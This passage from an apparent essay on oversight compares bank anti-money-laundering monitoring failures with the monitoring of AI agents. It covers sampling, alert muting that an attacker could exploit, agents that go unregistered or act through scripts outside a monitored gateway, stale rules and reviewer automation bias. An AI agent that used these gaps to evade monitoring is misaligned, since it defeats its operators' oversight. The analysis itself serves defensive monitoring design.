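Companies that run agents face the same temptation, because monitoring costs money, especially when a second AI model has to read each run. They can save money by scoring only a sample. In the previous section's example, a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

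| | Scores every action | Scores a random tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Harmful actions flagged a day | 9 | 0.9 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Recall among scored actions | 90% | 90% |
| Recall among all actions | 90% | 9% |

Random sampling cuts the queue to a tenth of its length and leaves every ratio on the dashboard unchanged, but the monitor now misses 91% of the harmful actions. Sampling is a sensible way to estimate how often agents misbehave, but a poor way to stop a particular payment. If the company can handle only 1,000 reviews a day, it would usually do better to score every action and review those with the highest scores, provided that it also tests actions that score below the cutoff.

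Muting repeat alerts is a reasonable way to avoid paging an engineer repeatedly about one fault, but it can do the same damage as U.S. Bank's 90-day rule. If the payment agent sets off a false alarm on Monday and the company mutes the agent's alerts for a week, nobody will be alerted to the R96,000 invoice on Wednesday. An attacker who knew about the setting could trigger a harmless alert first so that later ones would be muted.

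### Activity that never enters the system

TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, kept most of its transactions out of its monitoring software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2024, traces the decision to 2008. From about 2011, the bank did not monitor domestic electronic payments through the automated clearing house, which handles many American wage and bill payments. It also left out most cheques and all transfers between accounts at the bank.

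Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank left more than 14.6 billion transactions unmonitored, 92% of the total number. They were worth over $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. These figures imply that the software checked larger transactions on average, about $5,000 each compared with about $1,250 for the unmonitored ones.

TD never systematically reviewed which payments it excluded from monitoring. Excluding some low-risk payments can be reasonable, and most of the $18.3 trillion was presumably legitimate. The three laundering networks that prosecutors identified moved about $671 million through the bank. But in 2012 TD raised its own risk rating for domestic electronic payments, largely because it was not monitoring them, and an executive then rejected a proposal to start. Employees raised the gap again in 2019 and 2020 without success. Executives expected budgets to stay flat,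 and the bank spent less on its American anti-money laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

One of the networks, which posed as a jewellery business, paid cash into one TD account and quickly moved about $120 million to its other accounts at the bank. Money that leaves an account soon after arriving is a common sign of laundering, but none of these transfers raised an alert because the software did not monitor internal transfers.

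U.S. Bank had a smaller gap of this kind. It let people without accounts send money through Western Union at its branches, and Searchspace did not monitor those transfers because they didn't pass through an account. In 2012 the bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions, about half of them for non-customers.

Gaps can also arise by accident. At Metro Bank in Britain, if a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the data feed left out the account record. The monitoring system then rejected that customer's transactions until somebody updated the record. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA (2024), found that the system had missed over 46.5 million transactions, worth more than £31.5 billion, in about three years. Junior staff had raised concerns in 2017 and 2018. The FCA fined the bank £16.7 million.

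A vendor can't screen transactions that a bank never sends, so the buyers are mainly at fault in these cases. Regulators had criticised TD's monitoring since 2013, and might have found the exclusions earlier if they had asked what share of transactions the software received. An ordinary dashboard doesn't show that share, because the software counts only the transactions it receives. Someone has to compare that count with the number of transactions in the bank's own ledger. Metro had no consistent check of this kind until December 2020, according to *FCA*, a summary of the case by the law firm CMS.

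### Agents that nobody registered

Unlike a bank, which has a ledger of its transactions, many companies have no reliable list of their agents, so they can't work out what share they monitor. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, 82% of organisations had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, 41% more than once. Yet 68% reported high confidence that they could see their agents. The unknown agents were most often found in internal automation and scripts, and on platforms where employees can build their own assistants.

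Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The 418 respondents answered online in January 2026. An organisation that has just found a hidden agent may have good reason to feel more confident than before, although the press release presents the reported confidence as mistaken. An organisation may also have found no hidden agents because it didn't look. The 82% is therefore better evidence that unregistered agents are common than that monitoring is getting worse.

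Another vendor-backed survey had a similar result. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that 47% of 202 technology and security leaders lacked a reliable inventory of agents. Just over 46% could not easily produce a full record of an agent's actions over the past 30 days. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates compiled the survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. Both sponsors benefit from alarming answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding.

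The monitor may miss some of what a registered agent does. The payment agent may send most payments through a monitored gateway but also be able to run code. If it runs a script that contacts the bank directly, the log may show the command that started the script but not the payment. An agent that works through an employee's login is like the Western Union customer without an account, because its actions are logged under the employee's name. In the Cequence survey, 3% of respondents said their agents shared or inherited credentials from other accounts, and 32% required separate identities for agents but didn't consistently enforce the rule.

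Coverage is difficult even for a leading AI developer. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents in July 2026.

The vendor has more responsibility for coverage here than in banking, because it decides which platforms and connections its product can observe. Microsoft's outside check, for example, skips "classic" agents, though a buyer may reasonably assume that "agent monitoring" includes agents built with last year's version of the same software. The buyer still has to find its agents and connect them, and often nobody has that job. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff, in which 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring. The survey comes from Splunk, a maker of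 monitoring software, and its parent company Cisco.

### Rules that go stale

TD's software also applied old rules to the transactions it did receive. From at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no new monitoring rules, made no substantive changes to existing ones, and removed at least nine.

TD's treatment of Zelle, a service for sending money between people by phone, is the clearest example. TD began offering Zelle in April 2017 but didn't monitor any Zelle payments until March 2020. In August 2020 it added them to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. TD capped a customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days, so Zelle payments alone could hardly ever trigger an alert. In July 2021, executives told the OCC that the bank was carrying out "scenario based monitoring" of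 Zelle, which was literally true.

The bank also switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses in about 2011, intending to test and recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022. In that time the supposed jewellery business deposited over $122 million in cash in its main account, and the software raised no alerts on it. Prosecutors calculated that the old rule for such deposits would have raised about 161.

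Below-threshold testing could have caught some of these problems, and TD's executives knew why it mattered. In February 2018, another bank, evidently U.S. Bank, reached a settlement over threshold testing it had abandoned. A TD executive afterwards assured an oversight committee that TD did such work "for each one of our scenarios", but TD tested only one of about 40 scenarios between 2018 and 2022.

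TD's head of anti-money laundering partly blamed old technology, and a consultant found technical barriers to adding rules in 2021, so the vendor or the installation may share some of the fault. But the technology didn't stop the bank from removing rules, and TD never set up an effective manual substitute. Supervisors share more of the blame here than for the exclusions. The OCC told TD in 2013 to develop procedures for keeping its monitoring up to date, and in 2015 to improve its monitoring of high-risk customers. TD replied in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that new scenarios for those customers were in development, but it never introduced them.

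The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) puts the total criminal penalty at nearly $1.9 billion. FinCEN fined the bank another $1.3 billion and placed it under an independent monitor for four years.

A stale rule can appear to work on a dashboard because it is switched on, runs every day and raises no false alarms. At TD, a dashboard that listed Zelle as monitored would have been accurate.

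Agents can outgrow their rules much faster than a bank's products do, because an administrator may need only a few minutes to add a tool. Suppose a company holds any single payment above R50,000 for review, and then gives its payment agent a purchasing card with a limit of R5,000 per transaction. If the company extends the old rule to the card, it will never hold a purchase, even if the agent makes 50 fraudulent ones in a day. A gateway that blocks any action not permitted by a rule offers some protection, because the card won't work until somebody writes a rule for it. But that person may permit all card purchases just to get the agent working.

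Besides new tools, the causes can also include access that an agent keeps from an earlier task, or a new version of its underlying model that uses the same tools differently. In the Cequence survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the minimum access for the job. 34% of respondents checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it acted. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access, which may be based on what the agent was doing months earlier.

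## Why fear of blame leads to over-reporting

U.S. Bank and TD Bank monitored too little. Many banks have the opposite fault, which the industry calls defensive reporting. They report activity they barely suspect, so that nobody can blame them later for missing a crime. A more accurate monitor only partly fixes this, because the bank's caution causes these reports as much as its software does.

### A bank that cries wolf

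*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Előd Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal model of this behaviour. The model has two players, a bank and a government, and a single transaction that is money laundering with probability α, the base rate. The bank first decides whether to monitor the transaction, at a cost m. If it does, it sees either a high signal, which points to laundering, or a low one. The signal is correct with probability δ. The bank then decides whether to file a report, at a cost c. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and chooses how hard to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

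Nobody fines the bank for reporting an honest customer. Unger and van Waarden (2009) compare American and Dutch reporting in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, and add that US law shields banks from lawsuits by the customers they report. Takáts also assumes that a report is a yes or no, so the bank can't convey how strong its suspicion is. No one can reconstruct afterwards what the bank knew, so a court can't check whether its decision was reasonable at the time.

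Suppose α is 1% and δ is 90%. The chance of laundering is then 8.3% after a high signal and 0.1% after a low one. Let monitoring cost 4 and a report cost 1, in any currency. The bank's choice depends on the expected penalty for a missed case, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government finds the laundering without a report.

| Expected penalty for a missed case | Cost of not monitoring | Cost of reporting high signals only | Cost of reporting everything | What the bank does |
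|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 | Ignores the transaction |
| 600 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 | Reports only high signals |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | Reports everything |

The 4.7 in the middle row, for example, consists of 4 for monitoring, 0.1 for reports on the 10.8% of transactions with a high signal, and 0.6 for the bank's expected penalties for laundering that gives a low signal.

At a penalty of 300, the bank saves money by not monitoring transactions. At 600, it monitors them and sends the government useful reports. At 1,000, even a transaction with a low signal carries an expected penalty of 1.1, more than the cost of a report, so the bank reports everything. The government then learns nothing from the reports, because the chance that a reported transaction is laundering has fallen from 8.3% back to 1%. Very high fines are therefore worse than no fines in this model, since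 Takáts calculates that prosecutions return to the level they would have without any reports, while society also pays for the monitoring and paperwork.

The expected penalty can rise even if the fine stays the same. If investigators become twice as good at finding laundering on their own, an expected penalty of 600 becomes 1,200 and the bank starts to report everything. Takáts therefore concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate harder. By this logic, the Patriot Act was mistaken, though understandably, to raise fines after the attacks of September 2001.

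Informative reports can also weaken the effect of a fine. The government concentrates on the reported transactions and looks less at the others, so a bank that misses something is less likely to be fined for it. For some fines between the low and middle ranges, the model has no outcome in which the bank and the government both settle on a fixed course of action.

### When no fine works

For reports to be informative, the expected penalty has to be high enough that the bank monitors and low enough that it doesn't report everything. Takáts shows that such penalties exist only if

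m ≤ [(1 − α)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ)] c

With the numbers above, the expression in brackets is 0.99 × 0.8/0.1 = 7.92, so monitoring can cost at most 7.92 times as much as a report. At c = 1, a monitoring cost of 4 is within the limit, and any expected penalty between about 456 and 892 produces informative reports. If a report costs 0.4, the limit falls to 3.17, which is below the monitoring cost. The bank then ignores the transaction if the expected penalty is below 440 and reports everything if it is higher, so no fine produces informative reports.

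The cost of filing is useful here because nothing else deters the bank from sending weak reports. Takáts proposes that governments charge banks a fee for each report. Governments could return the money to the industry as a whole, which would keep the incentive without raising banks' total costs. He also warns that technology will probably make reports cheaper, which can cause crying wolf.

Technology can also help. With reports at 0.4, the condition holds again if the cost of monitoring falls from 4 to 3, or if the accuracy of the signal rises from 90% to 95%, which raises the limit to 7.1. Software that helps an investigator decide whether a customer is suspicious therefore makes informative reports easier to obtain, while software that only makes the form cheaper to fill in makes them harder to obtain.

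### Evidence from the United States and Britain

Takáts compared his model with American data from the years after suspicious activity reports (SARs) began in 1996. Fines and restitution payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks and similar institutions filed about 20,000 more SARs each year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 more each year between 2001 and 2004. But federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount of laundering hardly changed.

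This pattern fits the model, but a few years of national totals can't rule out other causes, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities after 2001. Takáts also counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so his figures leave out reports that helped convict someone of a more serious crime, such as drug dealing.

FinCEN's complaints are more direct evidence of why institutions over-report. In 2005 it worried that financial institutions increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". FinCEN has to process these reports, so it had a reason to complain about their number, but it also had a reason to want good ones.

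In Britain, individual employees of banks and law firms can go to prison for failing to report a suspicion. In 2019 the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, examined a sample of reports and found that many did not show adequate grounds for suspicion. Reading reports is a better test of defensive reporting than counting prosecutions, which depend on many other things. But some of the inadequate reports may reflect bad writing more than fear, because a hurried employee can write a poor report about a real crime.

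### Italy and the Netherlands

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) tests whether pressure from the authorities produces only junk reports. If it does, an inspection should lead a bank to file many weak reports. The study covers 736 banks in Italy in 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of them, and the study compares how reporting changed at those banks and at similar banks that had no inspection.

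Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports afterwards. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates each one for risk. Reports rated high-risk rose by 1.7 per bank each quarter and those rated low-risk by 1.6, and the share rated high-risk did not change significantly. The increase came mainly from inspections after which the authorities took action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

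Banks also rate the risk of each report they file. After an inspection, the number they rated as high-risk rose by 17%, compared with 7% for low-risk ones. The agency's ratings showed no such improvement. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have worked harder and sincerely believed their reports were better, or that they may have wanted to give that impression.

The Italian result is good evidence that pressure doesn't always make reports worse. It is less of a problem for Takáts's model, which also implies that pressure helps when banks start from a low level. Half of the bank-quarters in the Italian data had two reports or fewer, and inspections made banks about 8 percentage points more likely to file any reports. Large American banks after 2001 were probably in a very different position. The Italian study's researchers worked for the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence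 unit, which carried out the inspections, and the unit also supplied the quality ratings.

In 2005 the Netherlands gave banks more freedom to judge which transactions to report. Excluding those from money transfer firms, reports fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007, while convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. The Dutch authorities checked the banks' 2007 reports and considered 48% of them suspicious.

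Unger and van Waarden attribute the contrast with the United States partly to fines. The maximum Dutch fine for not reporting was €150,000, prosecutors usually settled for €11,250 or less, and the chance of any fine was close to zero. American regulators were fining banks tens of millions of dollars. This difference supports Takáts's model only in part, because the model predicts that a bank facing almost no penalty stops monitoring, and Dutch banks still sent useful reports. Unger and van Waarden point to a cooperative legal culture, in which officials preferred advice to punishment and worked out the new reporting criteria with the industry. They doubt that the United States could simply lower its fines, because severe penalties and lawsuits are deeply rooted in its legal system.

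Several other factors make the Dutch figures hard to interpret. The reform raised one of the amounts at which banks had to report automatically from €10,000 to €15,000, which alone would have reduced the number of reports. Money laundering had become a separate crime only in 2001, so convictions might have risen anyway. If money transfer firms are included, the number of reports went up, because two large firms had just come under the reporting duty. Dutch analysts could also compare each report with police, tax and social security records, so their success may owe as much to those records as to the banks' reports.

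Over-reporting may also deter crime. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, modelled the approach Italy adopted, in which banks judge the risk for themselves, and found that greater accuracy can weaken deterrence. A criminal who expects banks to report almost anything may avoid them, a benefit that counts of useless reports and missed crimes would leave out.

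### Reports as a searchable archive

In Takáts's model, reports serve only to show the government where to investigate. But law enforcement officers often already have a suspect and search the database for the name. The millions of searches that FinCEN counted in fiscal 2025 reflect this use. An extra weak report does little harm to such a search, because a search for one name skips reports about other people. If the report names the suspect, it may even contain an account number or a business partner that the officers did not know about.

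Analysts also look across thousands of reports for patterns that no single bank could see in full. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a FinCEN analysis of investment scams that use digital assets. The analysis drew on 33,904 reports from a little over two years, covering about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. Another analysis identified $17.5 billion that may be linked to health care fraud.

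These sums measure what institutions reported, not what anyone recovered or prevented. Anthony, writing for the Cato Institute, criticizes the reports for starting very few cases, but they can still be useful as an archive, since a report can help with a case it did not start. If that is their main use, though, it is odd to pay bank staff to decide which transactions are suspicious, because officers could search a complete record just as easily. Such a record would expose every customer to the police, though defensive reports already do this to some innocent people. Takáts mentions a false report about Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

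The archive argument is weaker for AI agents because a company that keeps full logs of what its agents do can search them after a loss, even if nothing raised an alert at the time. Someone still has to review each weak alert, although it adds almost nothing to those logs.

### What American regulators are changing

American regulators have begun to reduce the pressure to file. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with four banking regulators, tells banks that they need not file a SAR merely because a customer's cash transactions are close to $10,000, the level above which banks must file a routine report. They also need not carry out a separate review of a customer after a SAR to see whether the activity has continued. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and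 over the years cautious banks and examiners came to treat that suggestion as a duty to carry out a separate review, though no law required one.

The same document confirms that a bank does not have to record why it decided not to file. John Hurley, a Treasury under secretary, had acknowledged the industry's complaint about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" for such decisions, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. Under Takáts's model, if a report costs 1 and a memo explaining why the bank didn't file costs 0.6, the bank saves only 0.4 by not filing, and informative reporting breaks down as it did in the example. Without the memo, the bank saves the full 1. However, the FAQ answers don't change the law, and a bank that fears its examiner may keep writing memos.

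The larger reform is still a proposal. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would give institutions more freedom to focus their anti-money laundering programmes on higher-risk areas. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, notes that FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. According to Morrison Foerster, Federal Reserve supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and give less attention to isolated or technical ones.

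The public had until 9 June to comment on FinCEN's proposed rule. The accounting firm BDO expects institutions to have roughly 12 months to comply once the rule is final. It was still not final on 23 October, when Haque (2026) reported in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* on a debate over whether the overhaul would make supervision smarter or weaker. On 17 November FinCEN proposed another rule, on the checks banks make on their customers, according to the FDIC (2026), a banking regulator.

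If examiners forgive isolated misses, the expected penalty for each one falls, as Takáts recommended. Banks may not trust this yet, because a bank that misses a customer today can't know whether an examiner will later call the failure isolated or systemic. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer. A bank with a clean record might not feel threatened by that fine, since UBS had already paid $14.5 million in an earlier case. Lower penalties could also encourage a bank like TD to monitor even less.

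In September 2026 the regulators confirmed that banks may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, provided they don't reveal a suspicious activity report (SAR). This smaller step may directly improve accuracy, because a phone call can settle many doubts, and a bank that is afraid to make one is more likely to file a SAR.

### Reports that AI writes

Language models can now draft the written part of a SAR from the case file, which raises the concern that banks will file more SARs. Takáts cites a FinCEN estimate that a compliance officer needs half an hour to three hours to complete a report. At $50 an hour, a half-hour report costs $25. If a model writes the draft and the officer spends ten minutes checking it, the cost falls to about $8.

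Suppose that investigating the underlying alert properly takes two hours, or $100. With the base rate and accuracy used above, Takáts's limit is 7.92 times the cost of a report, which is $198 when the officer writes the report and $66 when the model drafts it. The $100 investigation is below the first limit but above the second, so cheaper drafting alone would make informative reports impossible. A bank in that position would do better to file without investigating.

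This prediction about incentives comes from a model much simpler than a real bank, and no filing data supports it yet. The number of reports was growing fast long before language models could write them. According to official figures cited by Unger and van Waarden, American banks and similar institutions filed 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. AI could slow the growth if banks used it for investigations, because it might find an innocent explanation that a tired employee would miss.

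AI drafting may also make reports harder to sort. A short, vague narrative used to be a sign that the bank had little evidence. A language model can turn the same weak suspicion into two fluent pages, so the officer who receives them has to read further to see how weak it is.

### Who gets the blame for an agent's false alarm

In agent monitoring, the vendor is like the bank and the buyer is like the government. If the monitor misses the R96,000 invoice, the buyer may cancel the contract and tell other companies why. If it flags an ordinary R12,000 invoice, a clerk at the buyer loses five minutes and the vendor loses nothing that day. A vendor that thinks only about the next incident therefore has a reason to flag too much.

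An automated alert costs the vendor almost nothing, so the vendor has little reason to hold back. Suppose a payment has a low score and a 0.11% chance of fraud, the same chance as a low signal in Takáts's example. If the vendor expects a missed fraud to cost it $1,000 in lost business, not flagging this payment costs it $1.12 on average. It will therefore raise the alert unless doing so costs more than that, for instance because the contract makes it pay for false alarms.

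Buyers do push back against excess alerts in ways that FinCEN cannot. They pay the reviewers' wages, and they can mute or replace a product that raises too many alerts. The vendor of U.S. Bank's system recommended a fixed number of alerts, which suggests that vendors also know buyers want fewer of them. The pressure is probably strongest on products that block actions, because every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Anthropic accepted more missed actions in Claude Code in return for far fewer needless blocks. A product that only sends alerts to a queue annoys fewer people, so its maker has more reason to fear misses than false alarms.

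The same imbalance can exist inside the buyer's company. If a reviewer closes an alert on a payment that turns out to be fraudulent, the log shows who closed it. Passing the alert to the head of finance takes one click and protects the reviewer from blame. If the company requires a written reason for closing an alert but not for escalating it, it repeats the mistake of the memos about unfiled SARs. The head of finance then faces the overload that Turan modelled.

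A company can correct over-reporting more easily than a government can. It can ask reviewers for the same short explanation whether or not they escalate, and count needless escalations as well as misses. It can also promise not to punish a reviewer who followed the procedure and was wrong. Takáts suggested a similar policy of giving banks that report well a period without fines.

Takáts assumed that nobody could reconstruct what the bank knew, which makes it hard to punish a false alarm fairly. A good agent log preserves the data the monitor had, so the buyer can check months later whether an alert was reasonable. Many monitors also send a score with each alert, which gives the reviewer more information than a yes or no. But scores can inflate, as the Italian banks' risk ratings may have done after inspections, and if a vendor marks every alert "critical", the scores no longer distinguish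 one alert from another. The buyer can detect this by comparing the scores with what reviewers eventually found.

Fear of blame can also make a company want fewer alerts. An alert that nobody acted on is evidence that the company was warned, and a lawyer may find it after an accident. If courts and regulators punish companies for ignoring alerts but not for failing to monitor, the cheapest course is to monitor less, as in the first row of the table. U.S. Bank stopped its below-threshold testing after the tests showed that it was missing suspicious transactions.

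## When software takes the place of judgment

An employee who fears blame can also let the software decide. A clerk who releases the R96,000 payment after the monitor gave it a low risk score can point to the score, but a clerk who holds a payment the software cleared has to explain why. Over time the software makes the decision, although the log still shows a person's approval.

### From a legal duty to a line of code

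Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed this problem in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), after a financial crisis in which banks had relied heavily on software to measure their risks. Regulators had increasingly told companies to manage risks in their own way, and companies had bought software to do it.

His argument starts from the fact that turning a legal duty into code requires choices. An American bank must report a transaction if it has reason to suspect a crime. Software can't apply "reason to suspect" directly, so somebody has to replace it with specific conditions. For example, TD Bank had a rule that flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 within five days, a condition that appears in no statute.

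Programmers and vendors make many of these choices. Caroline Bradley, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online law journal, writes that regulators may deliberately prefer broad principles to rules, but that the software then turns the principles back into rules. The lawyers, managers and programmers involved each understand part of the problem and communicate imperfectly. Bamberger objected to leaving legal interpretation to "private third-parties invisible to regulators".

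The interface then shows managers a score or a green light, but not the choices and assumptions behind it or how uncertain it is. Finally, managers defer to what they see, especially when accepting it is safe for them and questioning it takes effort. What a company does to comply can therefore differ from what lawmakers required, even though nobody accountable decided that it should. Bamberger's remedies include more transparency, regulators with more technical skill, and systems that leave room for human judgment.

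Ben Green and colleagues studied teams that tried to turn a bankruptcy statute into software. Even the teams that included legal experts mostly built tools that gave incorrect advice and didn't notice the errors. The Berkman Klein Center's *Code-ifying the Law* (2024) quotes their conclusion that the divide between the legal and technical disciplines makes translating law into code "fertile ground for errors, misunderstandings, and policy distortions".

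The argument is weaker where the law already sets a specific threshold. A programmer needs little legal judgment to code the duty to report cash transactions above $10,000. Code also has two advantages over an investigator's private idea of what looks suspicious. It applies the same condition to every customer, and outsiders can read it if the company lets them.

Bamberger's argument applies best when nobody at a company knows what its monitoring software leaves out. It doesn't fit the failures at U.S. Bank and TD, because the people responsible weren't deferring to the software. Managers at U.S. Bank knew what their alert caps hid, and TD's executives knew which payments they had left out.

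### Deference and fatigue

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. It can lead an operator to miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it.

Automation bias and fatigue both appear in a log as quick approvals, but they need different remedies. Fatigue grows with the number of alerts and eases with rest, while automation bias can affect even the first alert of the day. Automation bias may also get worse as the monitor improves, because a reviewer who has seen the software get 99 cases right has little reason to check the hundredth. A company that cuts its false alarms may therefore reduce reviewers' fatigue but increase their automation bias.

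A company could test whether reviewers miss problems because they are tired or because they trust the software's score. It could give rested reviewers a short set of cases, with a misleading score on some and no score on others. If the reviewers miss more problems when they see a misleading score, fatigue can't explain the difference.

Recent studies of people who supervise coding agents don't isolate automation bias as clearly, but they suggest that fatigue is only part of the problem. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, perhaps because they trusted the agent or didn't understand the commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most of the developers who reviewed code carefully still often approved some actions without close review. If they had only been exhausted, they would probably have skimmed the code too, so they seem to have decided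 where they could trust the agent.

### The 711 warnings at Citigroup

Both problems may have played a part in a trading error at Citigroup's London brokerage on 2 May 2022. Two British regulators described the error in detail in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms.

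A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but entered 58 million as the number of share index units and left the dollar value field empty. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created $444 billion of orders across 349 stocks.

| Control | What happened | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares | Cancelled 58 orders | $248 billion |
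| Soft warnings, which a trader can override | The trader overrode them all | None |
| Final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" | None |
| Entry checks in the trading algorithm's system | Refused 7 orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders | $163 billion, less what had already sold |
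| Two teams that monitored trading | Neither alerted the trader in time | None |

The trader cancelled the remaining orders about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid the two regulators a total of about £61.6 million in fines.

The soft warnings were badly designed. The system listed 711 warnings in one pop-up, 65 of them for hard blocks, and showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. One button overrode every soft warning. The warning about the total size of the basket was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, because the system lacked the market data to calculate one.

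Traders had also had time to learn to ignore the pop-up. According to the PRA, a trader involved in an earlier incident in November 2020 indicated that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months before that incident, internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

But the number of warnings can't explain why the trader submitted the order in the first place. Beforehand, the trader checked one field, which normally shows the value of the basket. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and read the figure that way, without checking other fields on the screen that showed the correct total. This closely fits Bamberger's argument, because somebody had decided what the software should do when it had no price, and the screen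 presented the result as if it were a real value.

The monitoring teams depended on software too. The staff who normally monitored these trades were on leave, and the team covering for them didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. That team was phoning trading desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The second team emailed about the orders 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

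The trader finally noticed the mistake on another screen. The bank's risk system should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if share prices rose. Instead, it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader had a clear expectation of what this screen should show, so the discrepancy exposed the mistake. The faulty value field had done harm because it matched what the trader expected to see.

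Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order's value, while the warnings that depended on the trader's judgment stopped none of it, so this case does not show that companies should rely less on software. According to the FCA, a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had never extended it to London.

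People still had to choose sensible limits, and Citigroup chose poorly. Its $2 billion limit for a single stock was more than 34 times the size of the entire trade the trader intended. The bank cut it to $250 million three days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Staff had loosened that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident.

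Citigroup had also had a warning about assuming that no alerts meant nothing was wrong. In 2021 a software bug switched off its check for duplicate orders, and the system generated more than a million orders in a single stock. An exchange noticed the problem, which Citigroup's monitoring staff had missed because the check that should have alerted them was off.

### What Siemens learned from monitoring its controls

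Companies have used software to check their financial controls for more than two decades. In continuous control monitoring, software tests settings and transactions every day, whereas an auditor would test a sample once a year or less. The market grew quickly after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made companies listed in the United States assess and report on their internal controls. Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008) describes the rise of one vendor, ACL, alongside the systems companies installed to comply.

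The best-known early trial took place in the American IT audit department of Siemens. In *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018, first published in 2006), Alles, Brennan and colleagues describe a separate system that could read data from the company's business software but not change it. They concluded that people had "grossly underestimated" how much of an auditor's procedures and judgment software can formalise.

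That finding counts against a strong reading of Bamberger. Walker's master's paper at the University of Arizona gives figures from a later account of the project. Siemens's auditors first thought they could automate 25% of their audit actions and later put the share at 68%. Each manual audit had taken almost 70 person-days, so Siemens expected to audit each site only once every two years. Many of the automated checks could run daily.

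However, part of the increase came from redesigning the audit to suit the software. Alles and colleagues considered some redesign inevitable, because the team had to separate what it could formalise from what it couldn't. A redesigned check may be better than the original, or it may test only what is easy to code. If an auditor used to ask whether a manager had a good reason for changing a supplier's bank details, and the software now checks whether the reason field contains text, the company can count the check as automated even though it no longer tests whether the reason is good.

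Siemens also shows that such checks can miss the problem that matters most. It later installed ACL's software widely, and Treasury & Risk reports the vendor's claim that such tools might have averted the company's bribery scandal. This is doubtful because managers had approved many of the payments themselves, some under sham consulting contracts, so a check for the right signatures would have found nothing wrong.

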